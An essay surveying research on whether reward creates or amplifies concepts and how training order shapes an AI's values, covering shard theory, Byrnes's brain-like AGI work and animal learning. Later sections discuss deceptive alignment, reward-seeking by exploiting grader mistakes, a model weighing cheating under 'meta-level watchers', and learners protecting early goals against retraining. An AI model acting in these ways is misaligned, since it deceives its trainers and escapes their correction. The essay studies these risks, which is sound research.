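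This would count as a new ability under pass@k alone, and it probably is one. But the model had to write a shortcut by chance before reward could strengthen it. Abdulsalam and colleagues also found that shortcuts emerged only when pretraining had organised the single steps into sequences that the model could later compress. Reward created the complete solutions by making rare fragments common and joining them.

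Experiments on combining skills lead to a similar conclusion, with one exception. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) first taught a model separate operations on strings, then rewarded it for applying one operation to the result of another. The model learned to handle combinations it had not practised, including longer chains, and used the same skill on a different task for which it knew only the separate operations. Training it to predict text from the same data did not produce this effect. In a blog post about the work, Yuan and colleagues add that rewarding the separate operations wasn't enough either. The exception is *Select and Improve* (2026), which used chains of arithmetic problems. Reward helped the model with chains of three to five parts if it had already seen worked examples with two parts. Without those examples it did not improve at all, although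 it could do each part.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, suggests that the answer to the dispute depends on whether the base model can carry out each step on its own and whether it ever reaches a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts. If it does reach one, reward can make that solution more frequent. If it knows the steps but never combines them successfully, there is nothing to reward until easier problems or worked examples bring a complete solution within reach. A model that lacks the steps has to learn them first. Similarly, reward in the encoder can build something new but has to start from something the learner already does.

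Recent work on AI agents, which act over many turns, fits this picture too. Yue and colleagues had suggested that longer interaction with an environment might let reward do more. In *KARL* (2026), a reward-trained agent that answers questions by searching for information did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts is a small number for ruling out a rare ability in the base model, but *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that a trained agent's lead over its base model grew as both got more attempts. The paper still traces the gain to strategies the base model already had. Reward shifted the agent towards the ones that made better use of retrieved information.

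### Value and abstraction in people

People also appear to form abstractions partly according to what brings reward. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) asked 33 people to learn which of two fruits a cartoon character preferred. The characters differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe angle. In each round, only two of these features determined the preference, and participants didn't know which two. They could learn a separate answer for each of the eight possible characters, or work out which features mattered and learn only four answers.

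The researchers fitted a learning model of each strategy to people's choices. In the first round most people seemed to learn character by character, and by the last round most were using the simpler description. Brain scans linked this change to activity in a region that represents expected reward. That link doesn't show that reward caused the abstraction, so the team ran a second experiment with 22 of the participants.

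In that experiment, people lay in a scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen grow, earning more money the larger it became. They didn't know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one particular feature, such as a colour. When they played the fruit game again afterwards, they used the simpler description in 123 of 176 rounds in which the rewarded feature mattered, compared with 90 of 176 in which it didn't. Rewarding the brain's response to a feature had made people more likely to build an abstraction from it.

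But everyone in the study could already tell red from green and see which way a stripe ran. Reward influenced which of these distinctions they combined and which they ignored, so the experiment is better evidence that reward selects and combines concepts than that it creates them.

Kaj Sotala has proposed, more generally, that concepts are tools for getting reward. If several situations each offer a way to reach the same reward, a learner benefits from treating them as one kind of situation. Sotala's example is a DeepMind network that learned Space Invaders from the game's score. The network came to represent screens in similar ways when their expected scores were similar, even if the screens looked quite different. Evaluative concepts such as cruelty, which group together acts that have little else in common, might form in a similar way. Sotala proposes that values are concepts that cover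 situations in which a person has been rewarded before, and that these concepts have become rewarding in themselves.

The obvious objection is that people form many concepts without any reward. Children learn that a tall glass doesn't always hold more than a wide one, though few of them cared much about volume beforehand. One reader of Sotala's essay argued that most concepts form because brain cells that are active together become connected. Individual cells may have something like their own rewards, but that isn't reward for the whole person. Sotala accepts that the brain also builds models of the world without reward, but adds that curiosity is rewarding and that different people are curious about different things. But if satisfying curiosity counts as reward, reward could explain almost any concept, and it becomes hard to say what the proposal rules out.

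### Telling creation from amplification

An ability that a model rarely shows before training can look new afterward. In an experiment in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a base model produced a target string in about 0.5% of its attempts. Training failed when the researchers rewarded only exact matches. When they also gave partial credit for getting close, the success rate rose to nearly 50%. Someone who had tested the base model only a few times would probably have concluded that reward had created the ability.

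The same problem arises for concepts, because a probe that finds nothing before reward may have missed a weak representation. One way to check would be to keep the encoder fixed and train only the decision layer. If the robot still learned to seek diamonds and avoid glass, the encoder must already have had usable features. The test would also need a network with random weights for comparison, since even random features keep some information from the camera.

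A more decisive test would start with two copies of a network whose whole training history is known. Researchers would look for any trace of the concept and delete it from one copy. From the other they would delete something unrelated but equally strong, in case deletion itself slows learning. Both copies would then receive the same rewards, with their encoders free to change. In the robot's case, the trace might be a weight of 0.02 on flashes. One rewarded approach to a diamond raises that weight by 0.019, so if reward can build the concept without a trace to start from, the copy without the trace should need only about one more rewarded approach than the other. If that copy takes many times longer to learn to tell diamonds from glass, or never learns to, then reward was amplifying a concept that was already there.

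## The view that inborn signals steer learning towards concepts not yet formed

An animal's genes are fixed before its brain holds any concepts, and no engineer hands out rewards as it learns. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has tried to explain how animals still come to care about particular things. In his account, the genome supplies signals that respond to simple cues, such as the taste of sugar, while the animal forms concepts of its own. Because the signals continue throughout life, they can attach to a concept whenever it forms.

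In *Two Subsystems* (2026), a chapter of an online introduction to the safety of brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning part, which starts out blank, and a steering part, which does not. The learning part makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, amygdala and cerebellum. Its connections begin at random strengths, so its output is useless to the animal at first. Genes build the steering part, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, with specific reactions already in place, such as goosebumps in the cold. This part also sends the signals that train the learning part. Byrnes thinks a squirrel's cortex and a person's cortex learn such different things mainly because they receive different signals.

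Each part has its own machinery for processing the senses. A mouse runs away from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird of prey, because a circuit in its brainstem detects such shapes. Its visual cortex may come to represent them too, but genes can't wire an escape reflex to that representation, for the same reason Turner gave about the concept of death. The steering part therefore needs cruder detectors of its own. It has no concept of debt, popularity or soy sauce, and these can affect it only through signals from the learning part.

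*Big Picture of Motivation*, another chapter, warns that this is Byrnes's current belief and not a consensus among neuroscientists. In *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly as a probable supporter of the idea that the cortex starts blank, and expects strong disagreement from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and cognitive scientists such as Joshua Tenenbaum. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls Byrnes's work a "remarkable synthesis", though the article's author had already proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specialised training signals for the cortex.

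### How a thought comes to make the mouth water

Learned circuits that Byrnes calls thought assessors link the two parts. Each assessor takes in the active concepts and predicts one of the steering part's signals. One predicts salivation, another the release of the stress hormone cortisol, and another whether the current thought will turn out well or badly.

Suppose a toddler eats a salty cracker for the first time. Her taste receptors send signals to her brainstem, which makes her salivate. This reaction is inborn and needs no concept of a cracker. The same signal reaches her salivation assessor, which had predicted no saliva a moment earlier. The error strengthens the assessor's connections from whatever was active in her cortex just before the bite, such as the sight of the cracker in her hand. In its simplest form, the update is

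change in weight = learning rate × (signal − prediction) × activity of the concept

If the signal is 1, the learning rate is 0.5 and "cracker" is the only active concept, with an activity of 1, the concept's weight rises to 0.5 after the first cracker, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. Now, as soon as she sees a cracker, the assessor predicts saliva. With nothing in her mouth yet, her brainstem has no other evidence, so it follows the prediction and her mouth waters. If food fails to arrive for long enough, the brainstem stops the saliva despite the prediction. The signal is then 0, and the weight falls.

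Years later, she learns what a restaurant is. The thought "I'm getting lunch" is active while she sits on the bus and still active when she bites into a sandwich, so the assessor can connect it with saliva after as little as one meal. Without a concept that lasts for the whole trip, the prediction would have to move back from the bite a fraction of a second at a time, over a huge number of lunches.

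A signal does not strengthen an inactive concept, as in Williams's rule, so the availability claim holds for any single signal. But the toddler's brainstem keeps detecting food for the rest of her life, so restaurants can start to make her mouth water long after the first cracker, even though her genes specify nothing about restaurants.

Values form in a similar way, through the assessor that predicts good and bad. In Byrnes's example, a cold person walks upstairs to fetch a sweater, and for about thirty seconds nothing pleasant happens. The brainstem can detect warmth and soft fabric but has no concept of a sweater. But warmth has followed the thought of the sweater before, so the assessor rates that thought highly, which keeps the person climbing.

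One participant in an online discussion of shard theory doubted that this could work for every concept. The salivation assessor can't distinguish reading a menu from any other thought that tends to come before food, and no bodily signal seems an obvious way to pick out thoughts about deception. Another participant replied that evolution might not need the concept of deception if simpler signals could make people cooperate. That may be right about evolution, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants an AI to care about honesty in particular.

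Much of Byrnes's account matches Pope and Turner's story of the juice pouch, including the blank cortex and the simple inborn triggers. The accounts differ more over what genes can do with those triggers. Turner argued that genes can't locate the learned concept of a person, while Byrnes thinks they can do so indirectly, by training an assessor to find it.

The brainstem has detectors for faces, voices and human touch. While these detectors are active, an assessor learns which concepts accompany them, and it later responds even to the thought of someone who isn't there. The steering part can then attach reward to that thought, which Byrnes thinks is part of how compassion works. In *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* (2025), he adds that the assessor updates only when such cues are present. If it also updated without them, every thought of an absent friend would count as a false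 alarm, and people would gradually stop caring about friends who were away.

### Chicks that follow and monkeys that learn fear

Newly hatched chicks are useful for testing this account because experimenters can control everything the chicks have seen. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, hatched chicks in darkness and then showed them animations made only of moving points of light. The chicks preferred to approach points that moved like a walking hen over points that moved like a rigid object. They showed the same preference for points that moved like a walking cat, even though following a cat would be dangerous for a chick.

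Their preference for a hen's appearance is just as crude. In *Development of Filial Preferences in Dark-Reared Chicks* (1988), Johnson and Horn found that chicks preferred a stuffed hen to one with its parts jumbled up, unless the jumbled one still had a recognisable head and neck. A stuffed duck or polecat attracted them about as much as the hen did.

These preferences guide imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, usually its mother but in a laboratory sometimes a red box, and then follows it. In *Predispositions and Preferences*, Horn and McCabe (1984) damaged a small region of the forebrain in chicks that had been exposed to either a box or a stuffed hen. The damage greatly weakened the preference for the box but had much less effect on the preference for the hen. This suggests that one system draws chicks towards hen-like things and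 another learns about the particular object in front of them. Morton and Johnson (1991), whom Byrnes cites in *Two Subsystems*, proposed a similar division for newborn babies and faces.

When the inborn system first turns a chick towards its mother, the chick has no concept of her, and that concept forms together with the attachment. A defender of the availability claim could reply that the chick already uses a concept of hen-like things to choose what to approach. That is true if a concept is anything a learner can use in choosing, but the chick ends up valuing a different concept. The experiments support Byrnes's picture of a crude detector that guides more specific learning. They don't show whether the learning part starts blank, which is the claim that many psychologists reject.

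Experiments on monkeys are harder to fit into the account. Rhesus monkeys raised in a laboratory usually don't fear snakes, but they can learn to by watching another monkey panic. Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, edited videotapes so that a terrified monkey appeared to be reacting to toy snakes, a toy crocodile, flowers or a toy rabbit. Each group of observers watched one kind of tape for 12 sessions. The groups that saw the snakes or the crocodile came to fear them, but the groups that saw the flowers or the rabbit did not.

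The same researchers then looked for simpler explanations in *Selective Associations in the Observational Conditioning of Fear in Rhesus Monkeys* (1990). One group watched film of a monkey that was afraid of a toy snake and calm around artificial flowers, while another group saw the reverse. The first group learned to fear snakes, but the second learned to fear neither. In a further experiment, monkeys used the filmed snakes or flowers as cues to solve problems for food. They learned equally fast with both, so the flowers weren't harder to see or remember.

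The monkeys could therefore represent the flowers and use them to make choices, and they were watching the flowers when the sign of danger came, but they did not learn to fear them. Even if reward and fear can attach only to concepts a learner already has, having a concept isn't enough to make them attach to it.

This is a problem for any assessor that learns equally well from every active concept, like the one in the cracker example. *Two Subsystems* lists fear of snakes among the reactions that the steering part's own detectors could support. Such a detector might make snakes count for more during learning, but it can't cause the fear by itself, because the monkeys weren't afraid before they saw the tapes. Harmless experience with plants might also have protected them from learning to fear flowers. That explanation works less well for the rabbit and the crocodile, since laboratory monkeys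 had probably never met either.

### Sensitive periods

Imprinting normally happens only in the first few days after hatching. This is a sensitive period, a stage of development when a certain kind of experience has an unusually strong and lasting effect. Yamaguchi and colleagues (2012), in *Thyroid Hormone Determines the Start of the Sensitive Period of Imprinting and Primes Later Learning*, found that the period begins when a thyroid hormone flows into the chick's brain. They also found that chicks that had passed the period without imprinting could still imprint if given the hormone. Imprinting itself helps end the period, because a chick attached to one object tends to avoid unfamiliar ones and so learns less about them.

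A lesson can therefore fail because of its timing, even when the learner has everything else it needs. A week-old chick imprints less readily than a newly hatched one, although it has seen far more of the world. If concepts were all that mattered, we would expect the older chick to imprint more readily.

This also makes animals an uncertain guide to how long early values last in machines. A chick's first attachment may last because its biology stops it from forming new ones, whereas an artificial network can keep changing at the same rate for as long as engineers train it. They could create something like a sensitive period by lowering the learning rate for the network's values at a chosen point, as Byrnes has proposed.

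### The plan for "mediocre alignment"

In 2023, Byrnes set out the plan for a future AI that learns much as the brain does, with a world model and a separate assessor that rates its thoughts. He doesn't intend it for language models, which he thinks get most of their abilities by imitating human text. He called it a plan for "mediocre" alignment because he had no strong reason to believe that it would work or that it would fail.

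Byrnes introduces it with a story about the moon. The person you admire most announces that the moon is the best thing there is, and you become obsessed with it. You might collect moon-themed cards, volunteer for a trip there, and object strongly if a villain planned to blow it up. Your knowledge of the moon hasn't changed, but your brain now values the concept much more. As a rough model, Byrnes treats the value of a thought as a weighted average of the values of its parts. If "moon" has a value of 10 and "poster on a wall" has a value of 0, a thought made up equally of both has a value of 5.

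The engineers would do the same to an AI with the concept "human flourishing":

1. They let the AI learn about the world until it understands human language, which should give it the concept.
2. They find the activity in its network that stands for human flourishing, perhaps by recording what is active when someone in a video says the words.
3. They set the worth of that activity very high, and reduce the worth of everything else.
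4. They limit later changes, so that this value can't fade and no other can become as strong.

Byrnes's plan makes the AI's values depend directly on the concepts it already has, as does John Wentworth's similar 2022 proposal, *Just Retarget the Search*. In Byrnes's plan, engineers choose the concept themselves and skip credit assignment, whereas in Turner's diamond story they still have to arrange rewards so that "diamond" gets more credit than "shiny". If Byrnes's plan worked, it would show that engineers can choose an AI's values once it has the right concepts, but not that they can do so by arranging the order of its rewards.

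Byrnes chose "human flourishing" partly because an AI can learn about it by watching other people. To make the AI value being helpful, the engineers would have to catch it being sincerely helpful and record what was active at the time. From the outside, they couldn't tell sincere help from help given for some other reason.

The recording might also capture the wrong concept. The activity that accompanies the words "human flourishing" in a video could represent flourishing, a person saying "human flourishing", or a person saying it in a video. Byrnes accepts this objection and suggests checking when the candidate is active and what it connects to before changing its worth.

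That would help, but he has since become more cautious about such checks. *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* points out that an AI might have millions of learned entries to examine, that they would keep changing as it learned, and that a company that stopped to study them could lose out to a less careful one. The changes matter more here than the number of entries, because the plan needs only a few of them.

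Keeping the AI safe before the third step is also difficult. The AI must understand human flourishing before it becomes able and willing to deceive its engineers or copy itself elsewhere. Byrnes hopes there will be a gap between these two points in which the engineers can act. They could widen it by isolating the AI and having it learn at first only through prediction, without taking actions. This seems reasonable, because an AI could learn what people mean by flourishing without pursuing any goal of its own. But Byrnes gives no way to measure the gap and admits that the plan could fail here.

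One problem with the fourth step is that an AI that valued only human flourishing might neglect to charge its batteries. It could work out each time that charging them would help people flourish, but Byrnes doubts that a real system could rely on planning alone. He would let useful habits regain some value through their connection with flourishing. Those habits might then compete with flourishing, though he expects a means to gain less value than the end it serves.

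A reader of the plan objected that people can't value what they can't perceive. Someone who tries to care about happiness but can't tell a real smile from a forced one will in practice care about upturned lips. The reader added that such mistakes give people a reason to resist correction. If a person thinks the moon is a paper circle on the ceiling, the circle is much easier to look after than a distant rock, so the correction looks worse by that person's current standards. Byrnes replied that people can care about things they will never see, such as creatures so far away that light from them will never reach us.

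Byrnes and the reader seem to be talking about different things. A person can have a concept of something without seeing it, as Byrnes says, but the reader is right that a value can't distinguish real smiles from forced ones if the concept it depends on can't.

### Byrnes's position in 2026

By 2025, Byrnes had become more pessimistic about the plan. *Perils of Under- vs Over-Sculpting AGI Desires* explains that a concept is a bundle of associations, which shift as the learner finds out more. Engineers could fix the value an AI places on "human flourishing" and later find that the concept's meaning had changed. Byrnes suspects that people underestimate this problem because they rely partly on their own feelings when they judge whether some strange future would count as human flourishing. An AI without human social instincts would have only the associations to go on when making the same judgment.

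A commenter replied that Anthropic's Claude models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they must have picked up in training. Byrnes had partly anticipated this objection. He thinks such cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Settling the question would require a situation unlike anything in the training text, and such situations are hard to construct.

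In *Notes on Technical Alignment via Human-Like Social Drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether an AI's reactions of approval and dislike should keep updating. If they do, the AI will eventually find situations in which the training signal rewards the wrong thing. If they stop, its concepts will keep changing while the reactions stay fixed. In 2023 he wanted to limit the updates, but he now thinks they should mostly continue, as they do in people.

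Byrnes now spends most of his effort on giving an AI something like human social drives. One drive would reward the AI when it thinks someone it cares about is happy, and another when it thinks someone approves of it. The second could easily produce a flatterer. Byrnes doubts that the AI would first win approval by being honest and then fix that motive in place before it discovered deception, as engineers might hope. Seeming honest immediately affects how other people react, so a learner that predicts those reactions will probably learn about seeming honest before it learns about being honest.

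This raises a serious doubt about letting concepts form by prediction and rewarding them afterwards, because prediction may produce the wrong concept first. The problem is smaller if the AI has learned the concepts of both honesty and the appearance of honesty before it receives any reward, but the engineers then need situations in which the two lead to different rewards.

Byrnes would rather start from an inborn dislike of being confused. He thinks that a person who strongly enjoys understanding things can come to admire others who explain things clearly, and then take pride in being honest and clear too. An AI with a similar drive might want to work out the truth and share it, even when people didn't want to hear it. His current favourite plan is to build such an AI and ask it how to deal with more dangerous ones. He writes of this plan, "I hate it and expect it to fail", but he expects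 the alternatives to do worse.

Byrnes also gives early training a smaller role than imprinting might suggest. Engineers can choose the environment where an AI starts learning, but it will keep learning after they release it. He compares this to children who grow up, move to a distant city and find that other habits suit them better. In *New Version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he advises anyone who wants an AI to stay aligned for a long time to "mostly forget about the childhood environment" and concentrate on the reward function, which keeps shaping the AI wherever it is. If he is right, teaching concepts before rewards will make little lasting difference unless something later stops the AI's values from changing, as happens in a chick that has imprinted.

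## The view that later training overrides the order

Other researchers have reached conclusions similar to Byrnes's by thinking about how artificial networks learn. They expect the long training that follows the first rewards to determine what a learner values, whatever the order of its early learning.

### High and low path dependence

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, compared training with high and low path dependence in *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). If path dependence is high, runs that start slightly differently can produce very different networks, so predicting the result requires following training step by step. If it is low, similar runs all produce much the same network, roughly the simplest one that fits the data.

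In one of Hubinger's examples, two rules fit the training data equally well. Engineers train a network to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another, then swap the colours. The network could have learned to go by shape, but it consistently goes by colour. If values form like this, a robot might come to value shininess in every run, whatever its engineers taught it first.

Part of Hubinger's evidence for low path dependence is grokking, in which a network learning arithmetic makes no real progress for a long time and then switches to an exact method. Whatever it learned before the switch seems to make no difference to the method it ends up with. Hubinger also cites Mingard and colleagues, who compared training a network with drawing random weights until some fit the data. The two procedures arrived at particular solutions with similar probabilities, which suggests that the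 path training takes has little effect on the solution it reaches.

There is also evidence against this view. When researchers fine-tuned many copies of BERT, an early language model, on the same data, some handled new kinds of example in the same way and others handled them quite differently. Reinforcement learning is even less consistent, because the same set-up can learn a task in one run and almost nothing in the next. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but thought the truth could lie anywhere between low and high.

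None of these results is about the order of lessons. The BERT copies show that luck can affect the outcome, but not that trainers can choose it. Even if the runs had agreed, trainers might still be able to change the outcome deliberately. One participant in the online discussion of path dependence imagined a network that reaches a certain result from only one random starting point in a million billion. That is about as unlikely as 50 coin tosses all landing heads, and a brief, deliberate change to training can easily produce a result that unlikely. For example, a hundred steps with a penalty on large weights produce a network that would almost never arise by chance.

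A follow-up post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022), describes how order could seem to matter until late in training and then stop mattering. In its scenario, early lessons determine which of two components a network develops, and an engineer can tell which by inspecting the network halfway through training. Later, a third component develops and replaces whichever one formed. The post suggests that this third component could be general-purpose reasoning machinery, which might handle more cases with fewer weights than the older, specialised components. A diamond value that looked secure halfway through training could disappear in the same way.

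Readers of that post objected to treating all of machine learning as either path-dependent or not. They expected the answer to vary between training methods, in which case engineers could choose a method partly for how well it preserves early lessons. The answer may also depend on what one measures. *Same features, different encodings* (2025) compared grokking with steadier learning on three small tasks, including arithmetic and recognizing handwritten digits. Both routes led to the same features, but the networks encoded them differently.

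Training with low path dependence can still produce a bad model. Hubinger's main worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. If training favours the simplest network that fits, Hubinger thinks it may favour a deceptive model, because a goal like "gold coins" takes less information to specify than everything the trainers want. The model can then work out that good behaviour serves its goal. This extra reasoning makes the model slower, which makes training less likely to select it. But if simplicity and speed determine which model training produces, changing the order of training won't help.

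### Training for intelligence

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects to the diamond story in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* (2022). Soares argues that rewarding a robot for reaching diamonds produces an unintelligent robot that goes to diamonds. To make it intelligent, engineers must put it in environments where it can succeed only by thinking. Rewards there will strengthen whatever helps it think, such as a drive to understand the world or to use its memory efficiently, and those drives have little to do with diamonds.

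Turner replied that the diamond value keeps earning reward because every task ends with a diamond. He agreed that other values would form, but asked why they would form instead of the diamond value rather than alongside it. In a related discussion, he compared the AI to a child and said that parents who want the child to care about the community don't have to make sure nothing at school ever interests the child.

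Another commenter put the worry into a formula. Suppose that each shard i has a level of activity aᵢ in the current situation and gives each possible action a score fᵢ. Then

P(action) ∝ exp(a₁ × f₁(action) + a₂ × f₂(action) + …)

When the robot meets its first maze, training could extend the diamond shard so that it also solves mazes. Or training could build a separate maze shard, and the diamond shard could become less active in mazes. If the second outcome happens with enough new tasks, the diamond shard will lose all its influence.

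We can apply Williams's rule to this formula by treating the activities as adjustable weights. A shard's activity then changes by the learning rate × the reward × (the shard's score for the chosen action − its probability-weighted average score over all actions). Suppose that at a fork in the maze, the maze shard scores the correct turn 2 and the wrong turn 0, while the diamond shard scores both 0 because it contains nothing about mazes. With both activities at 1, the robot takes the correct turn 88% of the time, so the maze shard's average score is 1.76. At a learning rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 for the correct turn raises the maze shard's activity by 0.1 × (2 − 1.76) = 0.024 and leaves the diamond shard's activity unchanged.

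At the entrance, though, the robot chooses between going in and wandering off. If only the diamond shard favours going in, the same reward strengthens it there. So Turner's claim, as he states it, holds wherever the thought of a diamond affects a choice, but putting a diamond at the exit doesn't guarantee that the thought will affect one. Engineers could help by letting the robot choose between mazes that contain diamonds and mazes that don't.

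Soares also expects trouble when the system starts to examine its own values. Most people couldn't kill a hundred thousand others one at a time, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this conflict might decide to care more about distant people or less about those nearby, and won't necessarily favor the value that felt strongest beforehand. Turner answers that a system that bases most of its decisions on diamonds would reject any way of resolving such a conflict that led to fewer diamonds.

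That works only if the diamond shard is active while the system reflects. One reader expected drives such as doing science or seeking power to have the advantage, because they are closely tied to the machinery used for reflection. This seems mechanically plausible, and it would put early values at a disadvantage, since that machinery develops late. Another reader suggested treating reflection as another training situation and rewarding the system when it reflects and decides in favour of diamonds.

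Two other readers argued about whether humans are a counterexample. Evolution selected people for having children, and they still have them despite developing curiosity and many other interests. But people with more education and income tend to have fewer children and spend their resources on other things they enjoy. On this evidence, later values can weaken an early one a good deal without removing it. Turner would accept that an AI's early value for diamonds could weaken in this way, since his story allows the AI to have other values too.

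### Displacement by the grading process

John Wentworth thought most of the diamond story was right, but that it had a fatal flaw because human graders make mistakes. They might reward the robot for approaching a good piece of cut glass. The concept "diamond" would then predict the reward wrongly, while a concept of what the graders will *take* for a diamond would predict it correctly. Once the robot has this second concept, training reinforces it wherever it reinforces "diamond" and also where "diamond" fails, so Wentworth expected training to favor the second concept.

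How quickly this happens matters a lot. Suppose Williams's unit has one input for "diamond" and another for "the graders will think this is a diamond", both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. Of the objects it meets, 98% are diamonds that the graders recognise, 1% are glass that they wrongly reward, and 1% are dull diamonds that they wrongly penalise. At first the weights rise almost together, because both inputs are active for nearly every reward. As the robot learns to approach recognised diamonds almost every time, those rewards change the weights less and less, and the mistakes account for more of the change. Each mistake either raises the weight on the graders' opinion or lowers the weight on diamonds. With these numbers, the diamond weight starts to fall only after more than 10,000 objects. Turner had in mind between 50 and 1,000 judgements, which would leave the two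 weights fairly close.

Pope and Turner doubted that the robot would have the rival concept. Pope pointed out that people rarely set out to stimulate their own reward circuits, and that even neuroscientists, who know about the circuits, usually don't. Working out what hidden process produces your rewards is hard, and networks often memorise the exceptions. Turner added that the robot would already have a concept of diamonds from its earlier training, but would never have seen the engineers grading it.

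Wentworth replied that the robot needn't understand the whole process. Human mistakes follow patterns, some of them simple. In one experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball. The concept "diamond" also isn't enough by itself, since the robot has to combine it with other concepts to get something like "approach the diamond". According to Wentworth, the outcome depends on which rule is shorter when written in the concepts the robot already has, and a rule that exploits a common mistake may be quite short.

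Pope expected both values to form, producing an AI that likes diamonds but prefers the cut and polished ones that people reward most readily. Wentworth thought even a small advantage in prediction would grow exponentially, so the better predictor would take control. They didn't settle which view describes real networks, though Wentworth later said the argument doesn't depend on exponential growth.

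Turner's claim that the first concept keeps its place is weakest here, because an established value stops others from being reinforced only where it already leads the learner to the reward. Suppose the robot approaches diamonds 99% of the time and glass half the time. By the same arithmetic as before, one mistaken reward for glass raises the weight on the graders' opinion fifty times as much as another reward for a diamond does.

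### Wheaton's order argument

David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* (2023), argues that language models learn things in a favourable order. To be deceptively aligned, a model must have some goals that extend beyond the current training episode, understand what its trainers want, and know that it is in training. Wheaton thinks pretraining teaches a model what people want but doesn't give it long-term goals or knowledge of its own situation. On his view, when feedback begins, training can direct the model towards a concept it already has, so the model doesn't need to form a separate proxy.

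The concept doesn't have to be perfect. If a model aims to follow instructions within ethical limits but has some of the limits wrong, its mistakes lower its reward. Since its goal is its understanding of what the trainers want, correcting that understanding also corrects the goal. But a model whose goal is to make paperclips can learn more about what its trainers want, and use what it learns to behave well, without that goal getting any weaker.

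Hubinger agrees that a model comes to understand the world early, but draws a more pessimistic conclusion. In one experiment, engineers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. While the coin stays there, learning how the game works brings much more reward than improving that goal. The model's knowledge therefore improves faster than its goals, until its understanding of what the training rewards is more accurate than the goals themselves.

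Hubinger sees two ways for training to close this gap. It can replace the old proxies with a pointer to the model's understanding of what the trainers want, in which case the early values disappear. Or it can turn the proxies into long-term goals, which the model pursues by doing what the trainers want. Hubinger thinks the second change is easier, because a pointer can easily pick out the wrong thing, just as a duckling that follows the first thing it sees will follow a person if it sees one first.

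The main dispute is whether training can lengthen a model's goals in this way. Training moves in small steps, each of which has to improve performance immediately. Wheaton argues that making a goal slightly more long-term distracts the model from its current task and brings none of the benefits of deception, so training should favor shorter-term goals. This seems right if nothing else rewards long-term planning. Wheaton expected developers to train for long-term goals eventually, but only after shorter tasks had taught the model what the developers wanted. That order is less certain now that midtraining by developers such as the K2 Team includes records of agents at work.

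However, Wheaton's argument doesn't answer Wentworth's. Wheaton explicitly leaves aside models that pursue reward directly and accepts that robots may not fit the argument, since there is much less data to pretrain them on. A model could understand what people want before it knows anything about its own situation and still end up pursuing whatever its graders approve of.

### Pretraining supplies the rival concepts together

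A language model is trained on text about diamonds, cut glass, kindness, flattery, reward and the training of AI systems before it receives any reward. Hubinger pointed out in 2022 that predicting research papers requires a lot of knowledge about machine learning. A concept here is something a learner can use in prediction, so all of these count as available when the rewards begin, and the availability claim rules out very little.

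This means Turner can no longer rely on a period in which the learner knows about diamonds but not about grading, and critics can't assume that the learner will form the intended concept too late for it to compete.

In a December 2025 talk, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, drew the hopeful conclusion that training could turn a pretrained model's concepts directly into motives. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but they had no concept of genetic fitness, so it couldn't become one of their motives. A pretrained model does represent good and bad, along with many detailed kinds of human character, so training could make these into motives.

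Carlsmith still thought it plausible that AI systems would end up with rather alien motives. He showed garbled reasoning in which a model considered cheating on a task and wondered about "meta-level watchers". This example suggests that the idea of being watched is available to newer models too, although Wheaton had argued in 2023 that ordinary internet text gives a model no reason to learn that it is in training. Carlsmith replied to the pessimists that a slightly wrong value needn't be disastrous. Someone whose idea of honesty differs a little from yours may be safe to deal with, as long as they use it to rule out lies and don't try to make the world as "honest" as possible.

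If all the concepts are available, the values a model forms depend on which concepts get credit for the reward. Suppose a model comforts an upset user and receives a reward. "Kindness" and "what the grader will like" may both have been active, and in Williams's unit equally active inputs get equal credit. The two concepts lead to different answers when the user wants to hear something false. If the grader rewards a flattering answer, training strengthens the influence of approval and weakens that of honesty, however early the model learned what honesty is.

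Trainers can also influence which concepts are active. Wheaton notes that they can tell a language model what they want from the first day of fine-tuning, which should make the intended concept more active when the reward arrives. Turner's suggestion to put a label under each diamond works the same way. Neither method depends on teaching one concept before another. Order could still matter if earlier training had made the model more practised at using one concept in its decisions.

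### Learners that protect their early goals

The mature AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* protects its values, for example by limiting how strongly its other shards can activate. The arguments so far have left out this possibility and treated a learner's values only as something that training acts on. If a learner did protect its values, order would matter more, because the learner would protect whatever it valued when it came to understand its training.

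Hubinger thinks that early goals could survive even without such measures. If a model behaves well only so that it can pursue its own goal later, it gets the same reward whatever that goal is. The reward then no longer pushes the goal to change, and the goal "crystallizes".

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith questions this with a thought experiment. An altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in exchange for billions of dollars to give away afterward. After every brick, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make them better at stacking. If Hubinger is right, the altruist can keep their values by stacking bricks as well as possible. Carlsmith suspects they would end up loving well-stacked bricks. The tastes and habits of attention that make someone good at a job are partly values, so training can't easily improve the skill without changing the values.

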